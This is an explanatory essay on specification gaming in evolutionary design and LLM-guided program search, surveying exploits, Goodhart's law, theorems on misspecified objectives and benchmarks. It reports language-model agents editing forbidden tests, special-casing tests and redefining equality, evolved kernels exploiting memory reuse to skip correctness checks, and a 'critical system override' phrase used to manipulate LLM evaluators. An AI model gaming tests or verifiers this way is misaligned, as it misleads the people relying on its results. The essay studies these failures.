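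That was suspicious, and since the evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bugs, the simulator was probably at fault. Some controllers applied so much force that the number was too large for the program to store, and it rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after 999,999. Software that stores a force in 16 bits, for example, records 65,535 correctly but records 65,536 as 0. The simulator therefore gave perfect scores for gentle braking to controllers that braked hard enough to wreck the aircraft.

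Lehman and colleagues describe no fix and no later runs, so we can't tell from this case whether another exploit would have followed. The obvious repair, rejecting any force above a set limit, would address the overflow but not any other errors in the simulator. Feldt's result was still useful, because it led to theories about using evolution to find bugs in software.

### Carbon atoms in one place

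William Punch's search for low-energy carbon, the one that put every atom at a single point, was meant to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. Lehman and colleagues do not give the physicists' energy formula. A textbook formula for the forces between atoms, the Buckingham potential, shows how this kind of thing can happen:

E(r) = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

Here r is the distance between two atoms, and A, B and C are positive constants fitted to data. The first term pushes the atoms apart and the second pulls them together. The balance between them is realistic at ordinary distances. But as r shrinks toward zero, the first term never exceeds A, while the second grows without limit. The energy is therefore lowest when the two atoms are in the same place.

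A physicist would not use the formula at such distances, so its behavior there normally does no harm. A search can use it there unless somebody adds a constraint, such as a minimum distance between atoms. In Punch's case, a new exploit appeared after the fix. The physicists then gave up, so nobody knows how many more patches the model needed.

### Deleted answers

GenProg repairs programs by evolving changes to them, and it scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. The tests for one sorting program accepted an empty list as output. They should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

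In another experiment, each candidate program's score depended on how well its output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though all of them were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test gave full marks if the files were missing. Every other candidate also benefited, so selection could no longer distinguish good programs from bad ones.

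Krakovna and colleagues call interference with the stored objective "reward tampering". They observe that designers usually assume it can't happen, which is a safe assumption for a program in a sandboxed simulator. But GenProg's candidates could write to the disk that held the answers, and a random change was enough to damage the answers.

A third project limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues write that better scoring, or bans on certain behavior, "eventually" led to properly repaired programs. The word suggests more than one round of fixes, but they don't say how many.

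### Which fixes held

Other cases in the same paper also have a recorded fix:

| Search | Exploit | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures bred to jump | Tall towers scored for the height of their center without moving | Score the height reached by the block that started lowest | Creatures with a long pole for a body flipped its foot into the air |
| Digital organisms that were not supposed to reproduce faster | Stopped reproducing when they received the inputs used in a separate test | Give the test the same random inputs as normal life | Organisms did the tasks that sped up reproduction only some of the time, so some passed the test |
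| Networks that learn which foods are poisonous | Ignored the food and alternated, because food and poison always alternated | Random order | No new exploit reported |
| Soft robots | Sank into the floor between time steps and got pushed out, which moved them along | More damping, a larger minimum body and better time steps | More realistic movement |
| Robots in a video game | Wiggled up walls through a bug in the game's software | Close the loophole | Robots walked around the walls |

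Most of the fixes that lasted removed the cause of the exploit, such as a predictable order or a faulty collision. The height of the lowest block was no better a measure of jumping than the earlier one, so it had a different loophole. Charles Ofria's last fix for his digital organisms worked because it tracked reproduction in the population itself instead of relying on a separate test. With so few cases, this is only a tendency, and authors may be less likely to mention a second exploit than a first.

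Two reinforcement learning cases fit reasonably well. In StarCraft II battles, Mikayel Samvelyan's team rewarded its agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the team patched this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. By contrast, a controller for plasma in a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable with coils meant for another purpose, which put a dangerous strain on the machine. The researchers removed those coils from its control, and the retrained controller succeeded without them. Removing the coils changed the representation, so there was no penalty to trade against a better score.

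### What each literature leaves out

The same design can appear in these catalogs as a surprise and in lists of human-competitive results as a success. Christian Gagné's team entered its 23-meter lens in the Humies, and Lehman and colleagues, including Gagné, list the same lens under misspecified fitness functions.

Neither the literature on human-competitive results nor the literature on specification gaming gives the number of runs behind its entries. Koza's list of 76 human-competitive results omits the number of problems the researchers tried and abandoned. The record of 11 successes in 11 runs on recent patents excludes debugging runs, where most exploits probably turn up. Lehman and colleagues explain that papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. If researchers spent three months fixing a project's score and one week on a successful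 run, the success would be recorded, but any exploits they found along the way might not be.

The counts therefore can't be turned into odds. Suppose successes and exploits are equally common, but researchers publish 90% of their successes and 5% of their exploits. The published record would then contain 18 successes for every exploit. Koza's 76 results and the 62 examples on Krakovna's list are compatible with almost any true ratio.

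Both catalogs also include only exploits that somebody noticed. A creature that falls over or a program that returns nothing is easy to notice, but a controller that would demand hundreds of volts in response to a millivolt of sensor noise is much harder to spot if the simulation has no noise. Some designs on the lists of successes may be exploits that nobody has tested thoroughly enough to detect, which is a more worrying gap than the missing run counts.

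Lehman and colleagues write that evolution probably surprises researchers most often through a mismatch between what they meant to select and what they actually selected. This compares kinds of surprise and doesn't estimate how many runs produce one. They leave measuring how common surprise is to future work and suggest a survey, which would still depend on what researchers remember and admit.

### Measured rates for language models

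Researchers who study language models have also measured how often specification gaming occurs. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed the expected answer of a single test, so that a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In another they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. A solution that follows the instructions fails in both versions, so they counted every pass as cheating.

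Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, counted how often a function had run so as to give a different answer the second time, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. The rates for one model, GPT-5, varied enormously with the conditions:

| Task and conditions | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|
| Repairs to large software projects, one test altered | 76% |
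| The same kind of repair, contradictory tests | 54% |
| As above, with the option to stop and ask for a human | 9% |
| Short programming problems, one test altered | 2.9% |
| Short problems, contradictory tests, loose instructions | 92% |
| As above, with strict instructions to stop and report bad tests | 1% |

Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those versions and stopped the models from editing the tests, but they could still write code to suit a particular test.

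The rate can't be a fixed property of the model, because a change in wording moves it from 92% to 1%. What it measures is also somewhat uncertain. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model given a contradictory test may repair the test and say so openly, which breaks the instruction but is quite different from secretly gaming the score.

Their own benchmark uses tasks that look possible but include a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the photo's metadata contains a clue pointing to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The benchmark has ten equally weighted categories, nine of which work roughly like this. The tenth measures how far a model shifts its estimates toward the user's opinion.

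In the newest figures, from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate of the nine agents tested, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. Rates varied widely between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 62% in mathematical research and 0% in five other categories, while GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 100% on tedious calculations and 0% on software engineering. Rates also varied with the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% in its maker's own system and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. Phan and colleagues caution that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

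Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used a method closer to an engineer's check on an evolved design. They set 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an entire operating system kernel, with one set of tests that the agent could see and another that it could not. The visible tests check features separately and the hidden ones combine them, as real use would. The measure is

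gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

All the leading agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but still did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. ImpossibleBench found roughly the opposite, with stronger models generally cheating more often, and CheatBench found that two older models cheated less than current ones. The results probably differ because a gap between two sets of tests also includes honest mistakes, which weaker models make more often.

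### Why the rates do not transfer

These figures measure gaming by finished models in use, so they can't serve as estimates for evolved circuits or lenses. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this from gaming during training, when a system learns to exploit a faulty reward. Evolutionary design resembles only the training, because the circuit or lens it produces makes no further choices.

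A language model also receives instructions in words, so it can break them while passing the tests. In genetic programming, any part of the purpose that the specification leaves out exists only in the experimenter's head. Telling most language models not to cheat makes them cheat less often, but a genetic programming system can't take such an instruction. The experimenter has to change the score, the constraints, the simulator or the representation instead.

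The benchmarks also plant an exploit or make the task impossible to solve honestly. In a design problem, nobody knows beforehand whether an exploit exists, and the intended design normally scores well too. Whether a search reaches the exploit or the intended design depends on how easy each is to find and how well each scores. Campbell's ladder was easy to find and scored well.

Then there is the number of attempts. A language model in these tests makes one attempt or a handful, while an evolutionary search evaluates millions of candidates and keeps the best. If each of N independent candidates has a probability p of containing a particular exploit, the chance that at least one contains it is

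P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Koza's lowpass run evaluated about 21 million circuits. If an exploit occurred in one of every 10 million random circuits, there would be an 88% chance of finding it at least once among that many, and the run would have returned it if it outscored everything else. This is only a rough guide, because real candidates descend from one another. Selection could find an exploit much sooner if partial versions of it already scored better, or miss it if they had no advantage.

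To measure the rate of specification gaming in evolutionary design, experimenters would have to fix the specification in advance, count every run and check the winning designs with tests not used in the search. The 2026 amplifier search by Jayasuriya and colleagues probably comes closest, and its separate tests rejected most of the designs. But that is a failure rate rather than a rate of gaming, because an amplifier can fail at a low supply voltage even if the search did not exploit the specification.

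## Theory: when a fitness measure leads to the intended design

Nobody has counted how often evolutionary design searches return exploits, but a small model shows what the rate would depend on. Call a design passing if it meets the specification, and acceptable if an expert who examined it would also agree to use it. Each passing design has some probability r of being the one that the search returns. If a run succeeds, the chance that its result is acceptable is

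P = (sum of r over the acceptable designs) / (sum of r over all passing designs)

Suppose 1,000 designs pass, 100 of them are acceptable, and the search is equally likely to return any of the 1,000. The chance that it returns an acceptable design is 10%. The experimenters then add a requirement, such as a limit on sensitivity to manufacturing errors, and 800 designs no longer pass. Ten of those 800 were acceptable, because no test matches an expert's judgment exactly. That leaves 90 acceptable designs among 200, so the chance rises to 45%. The requirement helped because it removed 88% of the unacceptable designs and only 10% of the acceptable ones. If it had removed the same share of both, the chance would have stayed at 10%.

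### Uneven reach

Real searches find some designs far more easily than others. The table shows how the answer moves if acceptable designs are, on average, easier or harder to reach than unacceptable ones:

| An acceptable design is | Chance before the new requirement | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as easy to reach | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Equally easy to reach | 10% | 45% |
| Nine times as easy to reach | 50% | 88% |

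The requirement helps in every row, but a single easy exploit can undo most of the benefit. Suppose one unacceptable design is as easy to reach as the other 999 put together, which are all equally easy. The chance of an acceptable result is then 5%. If the new requirement removes 800 designs but leaves that one in, the chance rises to 7.5%. Removing only that design would raise it to 10%.

This supports patching a specification after a bad run, since the exploit that a run returns is probably one of the easiest to reach. It also suggests why some patches led straight to another exploit. Once a patch rules out one exploit, the search returns the next-easiest design, which may be no better.

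Uneven reach can also keep a search away from a good design that the score favors, as probably happened with the ten-lens eyepiece.

Matching a patent is harder than producing an acceptable design. If 100 of the original 1,000 designs are acceptable and the patent's claims cover 20 of those, a design picked uniformly at random from the 1,000 would infringe 2% of the time. Genetic programming produced designs that infringed 12 of the 27 patented inventions. Either the claims covered a large share of the acceptable designs, or the searches reached the human-designed structures unusually easily.

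### Bias toward simple structures

Biology gives one reason to expect a search to reach the intended design easily. Evolution often produces symmetric forms, even though they are a tiny minority of all possible forms. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue that this happens because random changes to a set of building instructions produce simple results much more often than complicated ones.

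They illustrate this with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey that types at random on a keyboard with M keys has a 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing a particular string of 1,000 digits. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey can produce the string 010101… by typing a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, which has a 1 in M²¹ chance. An irregular string has no comparably short instruction.

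For many systems that turn instructions into forms, the probability that random instructions produce a form x has a ceiling:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

K(x) is approximately the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants for the system. With a = 0.75, the value Johnston and colleagues use to illustrate the rule, ten extra units of complexity reduce the upper bound by a factor of about 180.

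Researchers tested the idea with simulated square tiles that stick together at matching edges. Each genome described a set of tiles, and fitness was highest for shapes made of exactly 16. There are 13,079,255 such shapes. The 17 most symmetric ones made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population, which works out to each being, on average, about 330,000 times as likely as one of the others. Selection can't explain the difference, because all the 16-tile shapes had the same fitness. How often each shape evolved closely followed how often it appeared when the researchers drew genomes at random.

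In these simulations, the bias determined which of the equally fit forms evolved. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* makes a stronger claim, using biomorphs, simple branching figures Richard Dawkins devised to model how bodies develop.

Extending this to ladder filters is an inference, since Johnston and colleagues did not study circuits. A ladder repeats one section, so it has a short description. If simplicity bias applies, random recipes should produce ladders more often than irregular circuits with the same number of parts, even before selection begins. This prediction does not cover the component values, which can differ from rung to rung. The effect may also have been weak in Koza's basic lowpass runs, because a recipe without subroutines must include instructions for every rung, so repetition shortens it less. Counting the ladders that random recipes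 produce would test the prediction and separate this explanation from the simpler one that ladders score well at every stage.

*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) offers a different argument, based on the problem instead of the instructions. Many engineering and physical constraints follow from short equations, and the best answer to a simply stated problem is often simple too. If only one circuit is best for a job, then "the best circuit for this job" is a short description of that circuit. This argument would apply equally to human engineers and to programs, so it is a better reason than simplicity bias to expect them to reach the same design.

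Neither argument shows that a search favors designs because they are acceptable. Simplicity bias also makes simple exploits easier to reach. For example, an empty list is about the simplest output a sorting program can have, and putting all the carbon atoms at one point is about the simplest way to arrange them.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

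The regressional form needs nothing more than noise. Let the score M be the true quality G plus a random error:

M = G + error

Whenever a score is inexact, a design with a very high score probably has both high quality and an error that raised its score. If quality and error both follow bell curves of the same width, a design that scores 4 units above average has an expected quality only 2 units above average. The winning design is therefore usually worse than its score but still better than average.

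Extremal failures are more serious. A measure can track the goal well within the ordinary range but not outside it, either because the formula was only an approximation or because conditions change there. The carbon search and the aircraft brake both fit this pattern.

In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to track. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' test scores to raise them. The program that deleted its answer files did something equivalent by accident.

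The adversarial form involves another agent with different goals. In a story of doubtful accuracy, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An evolving circuit has no goals, so this form doesn't apply to it. The other three are enough to explain the exploits in the catalogs.

### When the score leaves something out

Goodhart's law describes what can go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when it must, for one kind of flaw. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the objective given to a machine includes only some of them. The main assumptions are:

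- the true value U rises whenever any attribute improves;
- resources are limited, so that C(s) ≤ 0 for every possible state s, and C also rises with every attribute;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the machine pushes its objective all the way to the highest level it can reach.

If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would go up, so the state could not have been final.

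Their main theorem concerns how far optimization can lower the true value. If some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimization will eventually push the true value to or below any given level, however low. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for every u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction has to make the state either impossible or undesirable.

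Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, where the true value is x + y and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. For a lens, x could be sharpness and y compactness. Neth's own figures are in the first and third rows below, and the others are hand calculations:

| Objective | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 10x + y | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
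| x alone, with y at least 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| x alone, with y at least −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

In the last row, x rises by 0.07 while y falls by 10 units. An optimizer will still select that row if its objective omits y. The 23-meter lens is a physical example, and the 250-millimeter cap in earlier runs worked like a higher minimum for y.

Neth has two objections to the main theorem. The first is that the theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and it may not be able to. A designer who starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a true value of 4, still gains from maximizing x alone if y can't go below 0. The second is that this condition is too strict, because it excludes any true value that has a lower limit. A lens that is useless at 23 meters is hardly more useless at 50, so the condition would probably fail for lenses, even though omitting length does real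 damage.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Evolutionary runs end after a limited number of generations, usually well short of the best possible score. The evolved ladder was still a good filter despite its unnecessary parts. An attribute omitted from the fitness measure would not suffer at all if it didn't compete with the scored attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, both similar to things engineers already do. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, which McConaghy's library of trusted blocks partly does. The second is to keep revising the objective, adding whatever now matters most per unit of resources. They prove that the second gives steady improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and the person revises often enough.

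Listing every attribute does not solve the problem if the weights are wrong, as the second row of the table suggests. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider objectives that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. Optimizing such an objective leads to a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Cross and colleagues prove that every such state, including the one people like least, can be reached by optimizing some objective of this kind. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but ends up sacrificing satisfaction entirely. The proof shows that such weights exist, but not how likely an experimenter is to choose them.

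Partial credit poses a related danger. In the worked example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an intermediate step earns one-twentieth of the reward for the real goal. Reaching the goal means a long wait before the next reward, so the best policy is to stay at the intermediate step forever. Partial credit for any output signal similarly helped produce the accidental radio in Layzell's oscillator runs.

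### Scores that nobody can game

If incomplete scores are dangerous, it would help to know which ones are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, whose opening examples include the evolved radio, use a strict definition. A score is hackable if there is any pair of behaviors, A and B, for which

score(B) > score(A) but true value(B) < true value(A)

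Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe. It sometimes rates two outcomes as equal when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

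That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose plan A cleans the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen, while plan B cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and cleans nothing else. Switching from A to B raises the score from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general, assuming a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If the robot may choose any mixture of actions, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviors exactly as the true value does, or if one of the two ranks them all equal. The score and the true value are both linear in how often the robot takes each action in each situation, so each has parallel lines or planes of equal value. Unless the two sets line up, some change in behavior raises one quantity and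 lowers the other.

The result is more encouraging when the list of behaviors is finite, because there is always an unhackable score that differs from the true value and isn't constant. But the proof constructs one by changing the true ranking only until some behaviors tie, so this score may be almost as detailed as the full goal.

These theorems apply to evolved hardware only by analogy, because a circuit's quality is not a linear function of its component values. They still suggest that a search over continuous values has many more chances to find a mismatch than a choice among a few fixed designs. A measure that is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition may never be hacked in practice. They call the definition "arguably too strict" because it counts pairs of behaviors that no search would visit. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed score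 led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of hacking that compares the optimized result with a starting policy. The score must correlate with the true value under that policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the score makes the true value worse than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition for a method that corrects a flawed reward. An engineer could apply this definition by using the conventional design as the starting point. The evolved near-infrared lens would then be an improvement if built exactly as designed, but a failure with ordinary manufacturing errors.

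### Longer searches

Whether more search makes exploits more likely depends on what has the highest score. Suppose the quality of honest designs follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score measures it perfectly. One candidate in a million is an exploit that scores 20 and is worth 0. If a search draws candidates independently and keeps the best scorer, the results are:

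| Candidates | Average quality of the best honest design | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1% | 3.8 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 10 million | 5.3 | 99.995% | Almost 0 |

More search helps at first and then does harm. But if the exploit scored only 3, longer searches would drop it for higher-scoring designs. The bare wire in the amplifier problem is a low-scoring exploit like this.

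In the general results, the size of rare errors is critical. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between score and goal, meaning how often the gap is extremely large. In the summary given by *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful if the goal has heavier tails than the error, but as the error's tails get heavier, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the classification to cases where the goal and the error are not independent, which matters for design because an exploit usually scores well and works badly for the same reason.

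Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about very capable AI systems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their assumptions, unlimited optimization of a fixed objective ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. But however little information the designer supplies, some objective gives better results than no optimization if the optimization is limited. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The catastrophe result assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except perhaps those in the same group. This assumption fits lenses badly, because a small change to a lens usually has a small effect on its image.

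### Stopping when the requirements are met

A search that stops at the first passing design gives an exploit no credit for its enormous score. In the bell-curve example, the chance of stopping on an exploit depends on how demanding the requirement is:

| Score required | Average number of candidates needed | Chance that the result is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 740 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 31,000 | 3% |
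| 5 | 780,000 | 78% |

Stopping is therefore very effective when designs that don't use exploits can meet the requirement fairly easily. It does little when they almost never can, because most passing candidates are then exploits. It also doesn't protect against an exploit that is easy to reach.

Cross et al. and Skalse et al. both mention another way to limit optimization, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of candidates. If exploits make up a fraction p of all candidates, the chance of picking one is at most p/q. In the example, choosing from the top thousandth gives a 0.1% chance of an exploit and an average quality of about 3.4. Maximizing over 10,000 candidates raises the average to 3.8 but makes an exploit ten times as likely.

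Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, apply the idea of "good enough" to each requirement separately. Every requirement has its own measure of error, its own test conditions and its own threshold. The aim is to minimize

P(error > threshold)

for a requirement drawn at random from everything the designer cares about. Once a design meets a requirement, doing better on it earns nothing, so extra sharpness could not make up for a lens that is too long. Koza's commercial amplifier project scored many of its requirements this way.

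They also propose holding some requirements back and testing the finished system on them. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements, with ten test cases each, to estimate within 0.1 and with 95% confidence how much worse a system does on new requirements than on the ones used in training. Error is the square of the amount by which a result misses its threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. The amplifier score, by comparison, had 16 elements. A handful of held-back tests can still expose a bad design, as the separate checks on the 2026 amplifiers did, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a design is good. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of requirements that someone thought to include in the pool.

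## Evolutionary search that uses language models to propose changes

Crossover and mutation change candidates blindly. Newer systems have a language model propose the changes instead. The model's prompt contains a problem description and a few high-scoring programs, and the model outputs an edited program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores that program, and the best programs go into later prompts as examples.

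Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in 2023 with FunSearch, which evolved single Python functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. It succeeded on four mathematical problems, by Ernest Davis's count. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, edits files hundreds of lines long and needs only thousands of samples, from larger models. Other groups have since built open versions. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

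*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) describes two ways of using AlphaEvolve. In "search mode", each candidate is itself a search program, with perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best solution found so far. One slow call to the language model can thus start millions of trials that each take little compute. In "generalizer mode", each candidate must produce a solution for any problem size, and the evaluator averages the candidate's results over many sizes.

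They suggest that searching among programs favors elegant solutions, because a regular object usually has a short program and a messy one may not. This resembles the simplicity bias that Johnston and colleagues found in biology. A language model probably strengthens this bias, because it learned mostly from code that people wanted to be readable.

### Matching a value or a structure

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a test on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them, improved it on 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

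Georgiev and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved it on several. In one failure, it searched for a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums stay small along every evenly spaced selection of terms. It reached 200 terms, or 380 with a hint about the structure, but the longest possible sequence has 1,160.

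Most of the matches are functional, because the score was a number such as an area or a density. In one problem, the aim is to overlap thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. AlphaEvolve's arrangements covered less area than a published construction but looked irregular and lacked that construction's self-similar pattern. In a related problem in a four-dimensional finite space, the evolved solution matched a published one exactly, up to trivial changes of variable, outside a three-dimensional part of the space.

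Hints made a large difference. One problem asks for as many points as possible to be removed from a q-by-q grid under a rule about lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve removed a number of points proportional to q log q. When the prompt mentioned that q^1.5 was possible, without saying how, the search immediately began to find solutions of that order. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 points and q^1.5 is about a million. Koza's group also had targets without methods when it took performance figures from patents.

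### Verifiers that the search exploited

One of the 67 problems was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. Alexander Razborov had already proved the exact answer, which is a curve, so the problem served as a test. Each candidate supplied 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's share of links against its share of triangles, joined the points with straight lines, and scored the area underneath. A smaller area was better, and the score fell below the theoretical minimum.

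The true curve bulges upward between its corners, so a straight line joining two neighboring corners passes beneath it. A network with half of all possible links can avoid triangles entirely, while one with two-thirds must have at least 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between those two link densities, Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 11.9%, but the straight line is at 11.1%, which no large network can achieve. The search had placed its points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

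Georgiev and colleagues fixed the evaluator using the fact that the minimum never falls as links are added and never rises more than three times as fast as the share of links. The new evaluator drew a flat line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, then scored the area beneath all the lines. That area can't be smaller than the area under the true curve, which ruled out this exploit, and the search converged on Razborov's curve. The impossible score had revealed the exploit, but on an unsolved problem it might have been mistaken for a record.

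In an earlier experiment, the search could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. The search kept finding highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the estimates were wrong. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, a format that worked on related problems. This would change how candidates are represented but not how they are scored.

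The evaluator can also be another language model. For one experiment, the researchers invented a puzzle with three guards, played by cheap language models. One guard always lies, one always tells the truth, and one is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. A candidate program could ask two questions before opening a door, and the best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Rewording the questions helped a little. The strategy that finally earned $110 every time told the guard that a "critical system override" required it to tell the truth. This exploit scored higher than the correct solution because the evaluator couldn't score the correct solution properly.

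### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found they were bogus.

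*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a correction in which Sakana said that this kind of search "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, from the makers of the benchmark Sakana used, describes an exploit of this type. The evaluator first runs a trusted program to compute the right answer, which stays in the processor's memory after the program has finished with it. A candidate then requests memory for its output, receives the same block, and computes nothing. The evaluator reads the right answer from that block and marks the candidate correct.

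Such a kernel also looks extremely fast. The score is

speedup = time of the standard kernel / time of the candidate

and a program that does no work takes almost no time. An honest kernel that runs twice as fast can't compete with it, so a search that reaches the exploit will keep it. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), a follow-up with a stricter test program, reports kernels that passed the older benchmark with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

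Checking the measured time against the chip's memory bandwidth can expose some of these. A kernel that has to read a gigabyte of data on a chip that moves 3 terabytes a second needs at least a third of a millisecond, so any shorter measured time must be wrong. A fake speedup of two or three times could easily pass this test, though.

Lange released about 30,000 kernels along with the results in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, which made outside checks possible. Later researchers still have to screen the archive. For a comparison on 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem and moved on to the next fastest if that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch.

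### Records and loopholes in 2026

The method has become cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known ways to pack circles, for a total of $28. The system is a single Python script that calls a language model once per round, and a separate verifier checks the packings. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports better bounds on how many 1s a table of 0s and 1s can hold without containing a forbidden block. A computer can check such a table exactly, and mathematicians want tables with more 1s, so the score is unlikely to omit a requirement.

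Lev (2026) used language models to evolve optimizers for the double-Gauss lens in a Leiden University thesis, *Lens Optimisation Using the LLaMEA Framework Specifically for Optical Lens Design*. Antonov and colleagues had tackled the same lens with a specialized search. In early runs, Lev's optimizers chose "phantom glasses". Each glass in the catalog has a whole number, but candidates could use fractional numbers, which gave the simulator better glasses than any that exist. Lev fixed this by rounding every choice to a real glass.

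With that fix, the best evolved optimizer reached a score of 0.000118 (lower is better) after a million evaluations. That beats the specialized search's 0.0003 but not the tuned reference lens's 0.00007. The evolved optimizer also finds only one design per run.

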